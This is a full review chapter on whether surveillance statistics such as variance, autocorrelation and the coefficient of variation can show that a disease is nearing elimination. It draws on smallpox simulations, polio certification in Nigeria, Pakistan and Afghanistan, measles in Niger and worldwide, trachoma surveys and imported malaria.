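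Cases fell by a median of 54% a year. If infections lasted 200 days and surveillance didn't change, that rate would correspond to an R of about 0.6. If treatment shortened infections, R would be closer to one. The 12 years don't exactly measure the bifurcation delay, because nobody knows when R fell below one in these places. They are also a best case, because Cohen and colleagues included only programmes that succeeded. Programmes still stuck at low case numbers have longer timelines that haven't ended.

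### A simulated smallpox campaign

Drake and Hay simulated both the approach to the threshold and the delay after it, using an SIR model of smallpox in 100,000 people with an infectious period of 12 days and an R0 of 4. Vaccination of newborns begins in year 350, and coverage rises toward 96%, quickly at first and then more slowly. (One figure caption puts the start in year 100, but only year 350 fits the rest of the paper.) With an R0 of 4, the threshold is 75% coverage. The campaign reaches it in year 381, but infection persists long afterwards.

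Much of that long delay comes from vaccinating only newborns. Older children and adults who are susceptible when coverage passes 75% remain so until they catch smallpox or die. If a quarter of the population is susceptible at the crossing, as at the endemic equilibrium, the model's equations imply that a typical case would still infect about 0.97 others ten years later and 0.91 after twenty. Coverage becomes high enough to eliminate smallpox eventually when it crosses the threshold in year 381, but immunity in the population takes decades to catch up.

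Drake and Hay added up the simulated cases for each year, subtracted the trend and calculated the coefficient of variation (CV) in a moving window of 30 years. They describe four phases. Before the campaign, the CV fluctuates around a steady level. It rises substantially once vaccination starts and keeps rising as the threshold approaches. After the crossing it fluctuates erratically, then declines as the disease nears elimination.

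This pattern is easier to recognise afterwards than during a campaign. The first 30-year window with no pre-vaccination data ends at about the time the programme crosses the threshold, so the CV can't isolate the last few years. An erratic CV could mean that the programme has crossed the threshold, but one bad epidemic could also make the CV erratic for as long as that epidemic stays in the window.

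The end of the tail is also ambiguous, because importation never stops in the model. With the published parameters, about 25 people a year catch smallpox from outside before vaccination begins, and more than 20 a year still do two decades after the threshold is crossed. Any period with nobody infected is therefore temporary, but the campaign can permanently shorten the chains of infection that follow each imported case.

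Importation also sustains the disease before the campaign. On average, only about 41 people are infected at a time, and the linear theory gives a standard deviation of about the same size. Fluctuations that large violate the theory's assumptions. They also mean smallpox would probably often disappear by chance and return from outside while R is still 4.

### Under-reporting and the forecast

Drake and Hay then assumed that surveillance recorded 95%, 50%, 10% or 5% of cases. The rise in the CV was practically the same each time, and they concluded that the CV is a robust measure even with heavy under-reporting. Missed infections hid most of the signal in the earlier calculation because the true fluctuations there were much smaller. Here there are about 1,250 infections a year before vaccination, so 5% reporting would find 62. Random variation in which cases are found would alone produce a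 CV of about 12%, while the true CV is near 100% according to the linear theory. The result probably holds for small populations with large epidemics and steady reporting. It is little guide to a disease whose case numbers fluctuate by a few per cent, or to a programme that searches harder as cases become rare.

Their most ambitious claim is that the CV can forecast when the threshold will be crossed. In theory the CV grows without limit at the threshold, so they fitted a hyperbola to its rise:

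w = a/(t − c) + b,

where w is the CV in year t, b is its baseline, a controls how steeply it rises, and c is the year when the curve goes to infinity, which serves as the forecast. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and fitted the curve to each run. The average forecast was slightly early, with a bias that they give as under 1%, and under-reporting made little difference.

The forecast in each run used data from the start until the CV reached 75% of its maximum. People running a campaign can't know that maximum until the peak has passed. A CV of 1.5 could be 75% of a peak of 2 or 30% of a peak of 5. The maximum could even come after the crossing, since the CV fluctuates erratically there. The cut-off therefore depends on information that wouldn't be available when a real forecast is made. A fair test would fix a stopping rule in advance, or update the forecast every year and report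 how it changes.

The 1,000 runs also all follow the same vaccination schedule and cross the threshold in the same year. They show that the forecast is right on average for one campaign, but not that its date would shift correctly for a faster or slower one. None of the runs includes a campaign that stalls. If coverage levelled off at 70%, R would settle at 1.2, but the CV would still rise as cases declined. A hyperbola fitted to that rise would probably give a date for crossing the threshold, even though R would stay above 1.

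Drake and Hay suspect that the bias comes from the shape of the curve, and theory supports this. A hyperbola suits the SIS model, where the CV grows in proportion to 1/(R − 1) near the threshold. In an SIR model without importation, the CV grows more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(R − 1), until R is extremely close to one. With importation, the CV stays finite because the average number of cases never reaches zero.

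The size of the bias depends on what the 1% refers to, which the main text does not specify. If it is a percentage of the 31 years since vaccination began, the forecast is less than four months early on average. If it is a percentage of the year number, 381, the forecast could be up to 3.8 years early, or 12% of the campaign so far. The year number is arbitrary, because the simulation could have run for 50 or 5,000 years before vaccination started. An average over 1,000 runs also does not show how far off the forecast for a single country's campaign might be.

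An early forecast is also more dangerous than a late one. If a ministry trusted a date 3.8 years too early and stopped raising coverage then, coverage would be about 71% and R about 1.18. Smallpox would remain endemic while the ministry waited for the last chains of transmission to end.

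## Polio and the problem of unseen transmission

Polio is hard to track with indicators based on case counts, because surveillance that finds every case of paralysis still misses more than 99% of infections. Poliovirus multiplies in the intestine and spreads mainly through faeces. Most infected people have no symptoms but can still pass the virus on. In a few people, it reaches the brain stem or spinal cord and destroys nerve cells that control muscles, which can cause permanent paralysis. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), an international partnership that has led the campaign against polio since 1988, defines eradication as the end of all wild polioviruses, meaning those that don't descend from a vaccine (GPEI, 2016). A year without newly paralysed children is therefore not enough to show that polio has been eradicated.

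### Infections per case

Poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one doesn't protect against the others. *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission* (Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues, 2015) puts the number of infections per paralytic case at about 200 for type 1, 2,000 for type 2 and 1,000 for type 3. *Inferring Numbers of Wild Poliovirus Excretors Using Quantitative Environmental Surveillance* gives similar figures of 180, 1,886 and 1,149.

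If each infection causes paralysis with probability p, the chance that n infections paralyse nobody is (1 − p)ⁿ. With the round figures, this gives:

| Type | Infections per expected case | Infections for a 50% chance of a case | Infections for a 95% chance of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 140 | 600 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,390 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 690 | 3,000 |

These figures apply to people with no immunity. People who have had the vaccine or an earlier infection can still catch the virus and spread it, without any risk of paralysis. If they account for half of all type 1 infections, the expected number of infections per paralytic case doubles to 400.

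Such sparse sampling removes most of the signal that leading indicators rely on. If infection counts in the population have an index of dispersion (variance divided by mean) of D, and surveillance detects each infection with probability q, the recorded counts have an index of 1 + q(D − 1). With q at 1/200, an index of 10 falls to 1.045, which is close to the index of 1 for independent events such as broken legs. Distinguishing 1.045 from 1 with reasonable confidence would take about 4,000 independent readings, or 76 years of weekly counts.

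Larger epidemics would be easier to detect in recorded cases. In the measles-like example at R = 2, the variance is about 410 times the mean, so the recorded index would still be about 3. Measuring it, however, would take several 11-year epidemic cycles.

### Silence lasts longest at the threshold

When R is close to one, a chain of infections can continue for a long time without paralysing anybody. If R is well below one, the chain soon ends, and if R is well above one, it soon grows large enough to paralyse somebody.

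The birth–death process makes this precise. Suppose that each infection lasts 1/γ on average and causes paralysis with probability p. After an initial period, the chance that a chain is still going and has paralysed nobody shrinks to 37% of its value every

1/(γ√((1 − R)² + 4pR)).

Without the term 4pR, this is the return time from critical slowing down. The slowing that the indicators are meant to detect therefore also prolongs silent transmission. In infectious periods, the formula gives:

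| R | Type 1 | Type 3 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 22.4 |
| 1.1 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If an infection lasts about a month, silent type 2 transmission at R = 1 fades over nearly two years. Missed cases have the same effect as a lower p, so if surveillance finds only half of the paralysed children, the type 1 figure at R = 1 rises from 7.1 to 10.

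This simple calculation holds R constant, but Kalkowska and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a much more detailed model. In their simulations of northwest Nigeria, two national vaccination rounds a year kept immunity near the threshold for type 2. Cases were very far apart, but the virus never died out.

### The three-year rule

GPEI's certification rule requires at least three years without wild poliovirus. *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3* (Kew, Cochi and colleagues, 2014) adds that surveillance must be sensitive throughout. The three-year period originated in the Americas, where the last case occurred in Peru in 1991 and certification followed in 1994.

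Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, gave the rule much of its theoretical support. They simulated polio in a population of 200,000 and calculated the probability of silent infection, which is the share of periods of a given length without a paralytic case in which the virus was still circulating. After two years without a case, this probability could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to fall below 5%, and after five years it was between 0.1% and 1%.

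Those figures assume that surveillance finds every paralytic case and that the whole population mixes evenly. Kalkowska and colleagues replaced both assumptions with estimates for particular places. They ran each simulation 1,000 times and calculated how many months without a detection would give 95% confidence that circulation had stopped:

| Place and virus | Perfect detection of paralysis | Estimated actual surveillance |
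|---|---|---|
| Northern India, wild type 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Northern India, wild type 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Northwest Nigeria, wild type 1 | 12 | 15 |
| Northwest Nigeria, vaccine-derived type 2 | 25 | 28 |
| Northwest Nigeria, wild type 3 | 34 | 45 |
| Tajikistan, wild type 1 | 5 | 5 |

Three years is far longer than necessary in northern India, where immunity in the model rises quickly and R is well below one. It is too short for type 3 in northwest Nigeria, even with the fairly good surveillance assumed there, which detects 80% of first cases in a cluster and 90% of later ones in the general population. All of these periods may be slightly too short, because the model counts the virus as gone once prevalence falls below a small cut-off instead of at zero.

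The rule is least reliable when surveillance is poor in the place where the virus survives. Duintjer Tebbens, Kalkowska and Thompson (2019), in *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication*, modelled a poorly vaccinated community within a well-vaccinated country, where surveillance detects 95% of the cases that occur outside the community. If people in the community mix with outsiders, the virus keeps causing cases in the rest of the country, and surveillance there detects them. If the community is completely isolated and only 10% of its cases are detected, it takes almost six years to reach 95% confidence that the virus is gone. At that detection rate, surveillance finds one type 1 infection in 2,000.

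Very small communities are less of a concern, because the virus runs out of susceptible people. In the same study, isolated and unvaccinated populations of 4,000 or fewer could not sustain transmission for more than five years. A population needed at least 20,000 people for a 50% chance of sustaining it that long.

All of these confidence figures, including the 95%, assume that vaccination is already high enough for the virus to die out. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues leave out lower vaccination levels because no confidence in elimination can be calculated for them. A programme that doesn't know whether R is below one can't find out by waiting three years, and if R is close to one, the wait may provide little evidence that the virus is gone.

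### Nigeria in 2016

Nigeria reported a case of wild poliovirus type 1 in July 2014 and then none for almost two years. According to *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria*, the end of endemic transmission was announced in September 2015, and two models of northern Nigeria had found that a single year without a case could be enough to support that conclusion. Famulare (2015), in *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?*, estimated an 84% probability that the virus was gone by the end of March 2015. If it wasn't, his model gave a more than 99% chance that a case would appear by the end of that year.

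No case appeared in 2015, but in July 2016 surveillance found wild type 1 in Borno, a northeastern state where conflict had cut off many communities. The virus was weakly related to one last seen in the region in 2013, so it had probably been spreading there unnoticed rather than arriving from abroad. The model of Kalkowska and colleagues had given 99% confidence after 18 months, but that figure was for the northwest, so Borno isn't a direct test of the model.

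In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) used the episode to test a different method. They estimated the probability of each step between an infection and a positive result. For paralysis surveillance, the child must become paralysed (0.5%), a health worker must report the case (about 90%), the family must provide usable stool samples, and the laboratory must find the virus (97%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a detection rate of about one infection in 230.

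They then estimated the chance that national surveillance would detect a low level of infection, one per 100,000 children, in at least one of Nigeria's 774 local government areas. It was only 5–9% a month between 2014 and 2016. At 7%, the chance of missing the virus for 23 months in a row is 0.93²³, or 19%. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the virus had gone would therefore raise it to 1/(1 + 0.19), or 84%, after 23 months without a detection. The full calculation gave 85%.

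The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who thought elimination was only 20% likely in 2014, because the last case had just occurred, would have reached 57% after the same 23 months. Nightingale and colleagues acknowledge that their starting probability of 50% could be optimistic for this reason.

The paper treats the results as validation because the method stopped short of certainty in 2016 and reached 98% confidence by August 2020, when Africa was certified and the virus was gone. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it comes from one country and two outcomes that were already known. With a less demanding assumed level of infection, one per 10,000 children, the method wrongly gave high confidence by mid-2015.

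The standard measure of surveillance quality also failed to reveal the problem. Each year, health workers are supposed to report sudden paralysis from any cause in at least two of every 100,000 children, as evidence that they are looking. Most of Nigeria's local areas exceeded that target, many of them tenfold or more. But a high rate for a whole area is weak evidence of good surveillance in the villages that health workers can't reach.

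Leading indicators would not have helped during those 23 months. A series of zeros has zero mean and zero variance, so its CV and autocorrelation are undefined. A longer window would have included earlier cases, but any trend in it would have come mostly from the years before cases stopped.

### Sewage, genes and vaccination records

Polio programmes therefore rely on other kinds of evidence. Infected people shed the virus in their faeces whether or not they are ill, so laboratories can look for it in samples from sewage works and open drains. In 2013, Israel found wild type 1 poliovirus in its sewage without a single paralytic case. Most Israelis had received the injected killed-virus vaccine, which prevents paralysis but does much less to stop the virus from multiplying in the intestine. When Kalkowska and colleagues simulated the outbreak, about a quarter of the runs had a year of circulation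 with no cases. Sewage sampling cut the time needed for 95% confidence that circulation had stopped from 15 months to 11.

Sewage sampling works well only where it covers enough of the population. In Nigeria between 2014 and 2016, sampling sites covered about 3% of the average local area's population. Nightingale and colleagues estimated that sampling had a 2.6% chance per month of detecting low-level infection in an average area, but a 96% chance where it covered more than a tenth of the population. As Nigeria added sites, sewage sampling became more informative than paralysis surveillance in mid-2018.

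Sewage could also supply better data for leading indicators. *Inferring Numbers of Wild Poliovirus Excretors Using Quantitative Environmental Surveillance* tries to use the amount of virus in a sample to estimate how many people are infected. Reliable monthly estimates from many towns would be far more useful than a handful of paralytic cases. However, rain, temperature and sewage flow also change how much virus a sample contains, so the effect of a wet season could be mistaken for a slow fluctuation in infections.

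Genetic sequencing can reveal transmission that surveillance missed. The part of the genome that laboratories usually compare has about 900 letters and changes by roughly 1% a year, or nine letters. If a newly found virus differs from its closest known relative by 27 letters, about three years of infections separate them. A programme that detects every important chain of transmission should find only small differences, so a large difference is evidence of missed transmission even if cases are rare.

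Borno had a warning of undetected transmission before wild poliovirus reappeared there. In a note from June 2016, *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* mentions a vaccine-derived virus found in Borno's sewage, with a long genetic gap between it and earlier known samples. Although this was not the wild virus, its undetected spread showed that surveillance in the state could miss polio for a long time.

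Programmes can't measure R directly from sewage or sequencing, so they estimate the immune share of the population from vaccination records and surveys and compare it with the share needed to bring R down to one. With the average R0 values that Kalkowska and colleagues use for type 1, the required share is 92% in northern India (R0 = 13), 87% in northwest Nigeria (7.5) and 80% in Israel (5).

*The final stages of the global eradication of poliomyelitis* (Grassly, 2013) lists the oral vaccine's poor performance in lower-income countries among the main obstacles to eradication. National averages also hide the communities that matter most. The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025* quotes a Pakistani official who said the latest campaign had reached more than 98% of its target population, while vaccinators still had trouble reaching parts of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, in the northwest.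 Nine of Pakistan's first 11 cases in 2026 came from that province.

### Pakistan and Afghanistan since 2021

Wild type 1 is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where it came very close to disappearing from the case counts in 2021:

| Year | Afghanistan | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 2 | 20 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 |
| 2026 | 42 (to 25 October) | 11 (to 1 December) |

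Afghanistan and Pakistan together have already had more polio cases in 2026 than in all of 2025. The figures for 2024 and 2025, and Afghanistan's for 2026, come from ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026), which cites a WHO bulletin. Pakistan's latest count comes from IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026).

Polio had seemed close to elimination before, but cases rose again. *Reflections on Modeling Poliovirus Transmission and the Polio Eradication Endgame* gives 22 cases of wild type 1 in 2017, 33 in 2018 and 175 in 2019.

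The virus could still have been infecting hundreds of children in Pakistan in 2021, when the country had one case. If it had infected 500 susceptible children that year, the expected number of cases would have been 2.5, with a 29% chance of one or none. Missed cases and infections in vaccinated children could make the true number of infections considerably higher.

A leading indicator applied to the 2021 case counts would probably have suggested that the threshold was near simply because there were so few cases. Annual cases fell from about 175 in 2019 to five in 2021. If cases had been independent events, that fall alone would have multiplied the CV of monthly counts by nearly six. The autocorrelation could have provided a check, but at least seven months of 2021 had no cases in either country, which left too few cases to estimate it reliably.

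R may well have been close to one in 2021. But even a perfect measurement of how far R was from one would not have shown which side of one it was on in these countries, or predicted how control would change. According to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026), the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in September 2024 and allowed vaccination only at mosques and other fixed sites. (ABC Color dates the suspension to October.) Any estimate of R from 2021 would have described transmission under the earlier vaccination programme.

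The effect of the ban is hard to isolate. Afghan cases had already risen to 25 in 2024, dipped in 2025 and doubled only in 2026. A delayed effect is plausible because susceptible children accumulate gradually. Afghanistan's current campaign aims to reach 12.8 million children under five, roughly five million of whom were born after the ban began. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan health officials instead blame the large-scale return of refugees from Pakistan. Both could have contributed, since refugees may bring the virus in but it spreads widely only where many children lack immunity.

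The case counts from early 2026 were misleading as well. In February, Bukhari's *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (2026) described a WHO report of a continued decline in cases. By the end of March, WHO EMRO's *WHO EMR Polio Bulletin Issue No.1434, Week 12* (2026) listed only two cases for the year so far, one in Afghanistan and one in Pakistan. But a large backlog of samples was still untested, and WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) warned that the results could change the assessment. An analyst calculating indicators that month would have treated some of the untested samples as negative.

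Sewage testing detected much more of the virus's spread than case counts did. In 2025, the two countries had 52 cases and 741 positive sewage samples, 651 of them from Pakistan. By mid-August 2026, Pakistan had only three cases but 118 positive samples, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026). The samples show that Pakistan was not close to being free of the virus. They also suggest that transmission there has declined since 2025, provided that Pakistan tested a similar number of samples.

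It is unclear whether anyone has calculated slowing-down statistics from real polio data. Drake and Hay urge elimination programmes to adopt such measures, but mention polio only as a subject for future simulations of how often and how accurately surveillance would have to report. Eichner and Dietz, Kalkowska and colleagues, and Nightingale and colleagues all estimate whether transmission has stopped, but none of them use variance or autocorrelation as a warning signal. A sensible first step would be to calculate these statistics from Pakistan's sewage records and check whether they changed before the rebounds after 2017 and 2021.

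### The withdrawal of type 2 vaccine

The oral vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus, which can spread from one child to another. This spread helps immunise people vaccination campaigns miss, but if the virus circulates for long enough among poorly immunised children, it can regain the ability to cause paralysis. Eradication therefore requires countries to eventually stop using the oral vaccine.

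The withdrawal of oral polio vaccine began with the type 2 strain. The last naturally occurring case of wild type 2 poliovirus was in India in 1999, and the Global Certification Commission declared the virus eradicated in September 2015. In April and May 2016, more than 150 countries replaced the oral vaccine against all three types with one against types 1 and 3 only.

Vaccine-derived type 2 virus persisted after wild type 2 had gone, and Nigeria found cases as recently as November 2014. Kalkowska and colleagues warned in 2015 that some countries would have to raise immunity before they could safely withdraw the old vaccine. In their model of northwest Nigeria, four rounds of that vaccine in 2015 eliminated the strain in every run in time for a 2016 withdrawal, while three left immunity near the threshold. Immunity to type 2 fell quickly after the vaccine was withdrawn.

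Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 became widespread after the switch. Nigeria had 52 cases in the year to February 2026, according to WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026), compared with 38 cases of wild polio worldwide. The Democratic Republic of Congo had 64 between January and early October 2026, according to GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026). The commission had correctly established that wild type 2 was extinct, but withdrawing the type 2 vaccine was safe only if the surviving type 2 strains could not spread among children who no longer received it.

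## Evidence from measles, trachoma and malaria programmes

Surveillance can find a much larger share of measles, trachoma and malaria infections than of polio infections. Researchers have used data on all three diseases to judge how close elimination is. The measles research includes a direct test of slowing-down statistics, though on simulated eliminations. The trachoma and malaria methods need much shorter records and are mostly used to judge whether the reproduction number, R, is already below one.

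### Measles in four cities in Niger

*Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues, 2022) tested eight statistics using models fitted to weekly measles case reports from 1995 to 2005. The reports came from the cities of Agadez, Maradi, Niamey and Zinder, whose average populations ranged from about 150,000 to 750,000. Epidemics occurred two to five years apart. The cities' highest weekly counts ranged from 60 to 1,845 reported cases.

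Their model adds seasons and an eight-day incubation period to the SIR model. They assumed that 70% of newborns were vaccinated, and estimated transmission, importation and reporting separately for each city. When predicting one week ahead, the fitted models explained from 55% (Agadez) to 89% (Maradi) of the variation in cases. They also predicted better than a standard seasonal forecasting method, even after a penalty for having more parameters. Predicting one week ahead is a fairly easy test, because next week's count is usually close to this week's, but these simulations are still much closer to a real disease than the earlier ones.

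The records contain epidemics but no elimination, so Tredennick and colleagues had to simulate elimination. They ran the model for each city for 50 years at 70% vaccination coverage, then raised coverage steadily toward 100%. They calculated each statistic over two equally long periods, one just before the rise and one from its start until coverage reached the critical coverage p*, based on the highest R0 of the year. They did this 500 times for each city and for several speeds of vaccination.

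The re-emergence simulations started each city with nobody infected and few people susceptible, as if a large epidemic had just ended. Births then rebuilt the susceptible population until R reached one, and the analysis compared the second half of that period with the first.

| Statistic | Re-emergence | Elimination |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of cases | Rises, AUC often near 1 | Falls, reliable |
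| Variance | Rises, AUC often near 1 | Falls, reliable |
| Autocovariance | Rises, AUC often near 1 | Falls, reliable |
| Autocorrelation | Rises, AUC often near 1 | Unreliable |
| Index of dispersion | Rises, AUC often near 1 | Unreliable |
| CV | Poor | Unreliable |
| Skewness and kurtosis | Poor | Unreliable |

Even the three reliable statistics separated the periods less well for elimination than for re-emergence. They did worse still in the smaller cities and when vaccination rose quickly.

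The elimination results only weakly support critical slowing down. The mean falls because vaccination prevents cases, and the variance falls with it, as it does in O'Regan and Drake's SIR model. Autocovariance will fall with the variance if the autocorrelation doesn't change much. All three reliable statistics may therefore reflect the same decline in cases, which a health ministry can see without calculating them. Autocorrelation, which measures slowing most directly, was not a strong indicator. Tredennick and colleagues accept that the standard theory seems less useful here, and suggest that interpreting the changes would require a model that includes seasons, epidemic cycles and local extinction.

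The comparison also doesn't include a campaign that stalled. If coverage had stopped at 90%, cases and variance would have fallen too, but R would still be 1.5 for a disease with an R0 of 15, above the elimination threshold of 1.

Re-emergence seems easier to anticipate, since the autocorrelation and variance rose together. But the highest AUCs came from cities that started with very few susceptible people, so that R took years to return to one. When Tredennick and colleagues started with half the fitted number of susceptible people, the AUCs were already low for most cities. Large simulated outbreaks always reduced the susceptible population below that level in Niamey, but did so only 26% of the time in Zinder, 21% in Maradi and 0.9% in Agadez, so the warning would usually have been poor in those three cities.

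### The measles path

*Measles and the canonical path to elimination* (Graham, Winter and colleagues, 2019) plots every country's average measles incidence against the coefficient of variation (CV) of its annual incidence, using cases reported to WHO from 1980 to 2017. Each CV covers the previous ten years, so the plotted positions begin in 1990. Both measures give the most weight to data from about two years earlier.

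Countries tend to follow the same path through this plot, starting with high incidence that varies little from year to year. As vaccination rises and birth rates fall, incidence drops and becomes erratic, with quiet years between outbreaks. Near elimination, both incidence and variation approach zero. The coefficient of variation can't be calculated from ten years without cases, so its final value of zero is presumably a convention. Simulations based only on births, deaths, age structure and vaccination coverage produced broadly the same path.

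Graham and colleagues turned this into a scale by joining the average path of African countries (1990–2007) to that of countries in the Americas (1995–2014). Africa in 2008 was almost exactly where the Americas were in 1995. They measured a country's progress by the nearest point on this combined path, with Africa's 1990 position as 0% and the Americas' 2014 position as 100%.

The path predicted the direction of a country's next move, to within 45 degrees, 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random directions. The path is therefore informative, but this comparison overstates its predictive value, because the path was partly derived from data on African and American countries and successive positions share most of their data.

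Graham and colleagues propose using the path to plan vaccination campaigns. Countries at the same position tend to have susceptible people of similar ages, so planners could estimate those ages without expensive blood surveys. At almost every position, at least half of susceptible people are five or older, so a campaign for children under five would miss them. Planners usually choose which ages to vaccinate based on recent cases, which can be misleading. In Malawi's large 2010 outbreak, for example, the ages of cases varied much more than in previous years.

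### Slowing down or small numbers

The rise in the coefficient of variation along the path resembles the one theory predicts near the threshold, but falling case numbers alone could also cause it.

The simplest version of that objection doesn't work for measles, because cases come in outbreaks and the coefficient of variation (CV) depends more on the number of outbreaks than on the number of cases. If cases were independent, a country with 10,000 a year would have a CV of 1%, and a fall to 100 cases would raise it only to 10%. With an average of two independent, equal-sized outbreaks a year, the CV is 71% whether each has 50 cases or 5,000. With an average of one every two years, it is 141%.

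Outbreaks can become sporadic while R is still far above one. Graham and colleagues explain the path to elimination using critical community size, the population needed to sustain measles without reintroduction. Without vaccination, this is usually 250,000 to 500,000 people. If a city of a million vaccinates 85% of its newborns, it has about as many susceptible babies each year as an unvaccinated city of 150,000. Measles will probably die out there between epidemics and return from outside. But with an R0 of 15, R is still 2.25.

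A small island with no vaccination would also have sporadic outbreaks, so it might appear well along the path to elimination even with an R of 15. Graham and colleagues found that small countries had lower incidence than their simulations predicted, and suspect that neighbouring countries affect small countries more than larger ones.

This doesn't rule out critical slowing down. In the SIR model, recovery from disturbances slows and epidemics move further apart as vaccination rises. But ten annual counts are too few to measure autocorrelation, because chance alone gives an error of about 0.3. The path is better understood as a record of how countries' epidemics have changed than as a measurement of R.

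### Losing elimination status

Countries can move backward on the path to elimination. Graham and colleagues defined the path only up to 2014, partly because measles resurged in the Americas from 2015 to 2017. In 2018, Venezuela had more than 5,000 cases and Brazil more than 2,000, and the region lost its elimination status. In November 2025, the Pan American Health Organization announced that Canada had lost its elimination status because the same strain had been spreading there for more than a year. The region, which had regained its status in the meantime, lost it again.

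A country officially eliminates measles when it interrupts transmission for at least 12 months, and can have this verified after 36 months, according to *Prediction of measles elimination in Côte d’Ivoire by 2030*. *Case Ascertainment of Measles during a Large Outbreak* cites a progress report covering 2000 to 2022, in which 83 of 194 countries reported elimination, nine had re-established it, and 102 had not achieved it.

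A country that loses its measles elimination status because a chain of transmission has lasted a year probably has an R close to or above one, at least in some communities. If a measles infection takes two weeks to produce the next one, and we use that as the length of an infection in the birth–death process, about one imported case in 125 would start a chain lasting a year at R = 0.9. At R = 0.5, only about one in a million would. But the rule shows the problem a year late, and a country with hundreds of imported cases could break it with R still at 0.9.

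### Trachoma across many villages

Trachoma is an eye infection caused by the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis*, and repeated infections can cause blindness. Programmes treat whole communities with the antibiotic azithromycin and promote face washing and latrines. Because they work in many villages at once, a single survey across these villages might show whether infection is disappearing, without years of data from any one village.

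The argument starts with the birth–death process. If R is the same in every village and below one, many villages eventually have no infection. Among those that still have some, the share with exactly n infected people approaches

(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹.

This is a geometric distribution, in which each additional infected person multiplies the probability by R. At R = 0.9, 10% of the infected villages have one infected person, 9% have two and 8.1% have three. Infected villages have an average of ten infected people, but about 4% have more than 30. Prevalence, which can take almost any value between 0 and 1, follows the continuous equivalent, an exponential distribution.

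*The distribution of the prevalence of ocular chlamydial infection* (Lietman, Gebre and colleagues, 2015) tested this prediction in two areas of Ethiopia where repeated surveys had shown infection disappearing. Of the distributions it compared, the geometric best balanced fit and simplicity in both areas, but they contained only 24 communities in total.

*The Distribution of Ocular Chlamydia Prevalence across Tanzanian Communities* (Rahman, West and colleagues, 2015) covered a larger sample of 75 randomly chosen communities in Tanzania. In 1999, an average of 50% of those surveyed had clinical signs of trachoma. By 2007–2008, after at least three annual rounds of azithromycin, the average was 9.5%. Swabs from children aged five and under showed an average infection prevalence of 5.3%, ranging from zero to 25%.

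Rahman and colleagues fitted 12 distributions and ranked them by AICc, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower is better:

| Distribution | AICc | Can it take an exponential shape? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 425.6 | Yes |
| Beta | 427.5 | Yes |
| Gamma | 427.7 | Yes |
| Weibull | 427.7 | Yes |
| Cauchy | 435.2 | No |
| Log-normal | 486.6 | No |

The exponential distribution ranked above the beta, gamma and Weibull only because it has fewer parameters. Those three fitted slightly better before the penalty for extra parameters, but their fitted shapes were almost exactly exponential. The gamma distribution, for example, is exponential when its shape parameter is 1, and the estimate was 0.98 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.65). The data fit the prediction well, although they would also fit shapes somewhat different from an exponential.

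Under the fitted exponential distribution, about 11 of 75 communities should have a prevalence above 10%, and there is a 44% chance that at least one exceeds 25%. A single community at 25% is therefore not good evidence of a transmission hot spot or a failed programme. Rahman and colleagues point out that prevalence in such communities tends to fall toward the average in later surveys, even if conditions don't change.

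They also suggest that one survey could show whether infection is dying out. This is much less convincing, because the distribution can be geometric even when R is above one. Suppose that treatment leaves one infection in each village and transmission then resumes at R = 1.3. As long as infection stays rare, the number infected in the villages that still have it is again geometric. After just under four infectious periods, the average in those villages is ten, and the distribution is identical to the one at R = 0.9, even though infection is growing rather than dying out. The share of villages with no infection would differ, but a manager wouldn't know what share to expect.

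Differences in transmission between villages also complicate the test. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge these differences and offer a more general reason to expect an exponential distribution. The exponential has the greatest entropy, or disorder, of any distribution of non-negative values with a given average, so many unrelated processes could tend toward it. If so, finding an exponential is weaker evidence that infection is disappearing.

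Both studies looked at places where trachoma was already known to be declining, and neither included a comparison group where it was not. Nash, Sata and colleagues (2024), in *The Epidemiology of Ocular Chlamydia trachomatis Infection*, studied seven neighbouring districts in Ethiopia's Amhara region with persistent trachoma, meaning that at least two surveys had found a clinical sign of the disease in 5% or more of children aged one to nine. If infection across villages in such districts also followed an exponential distribution, the single-survey test would lose most of its value.

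### Imported malaria

Malaria programmes near elimination usually investigate where each patient caught the infection. *Measuring the path toward malaria elimination* (Churcher and colleagues, 2014) proposed using the share of cases that are imported to judge whether local transmission could sustain itself. *How absolute is zero?* similarly defines endemic malaria as transmission that would continue if importation stopped.

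Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues (2013), in *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses*, derived the underlying formula for infections that people catch from animals. With R below one, chains contain 1/(1 − R) cases on average, so the cases from outside that start them make up a share 1 − R of the total, and

R = 1 − (imported cases / all cases).

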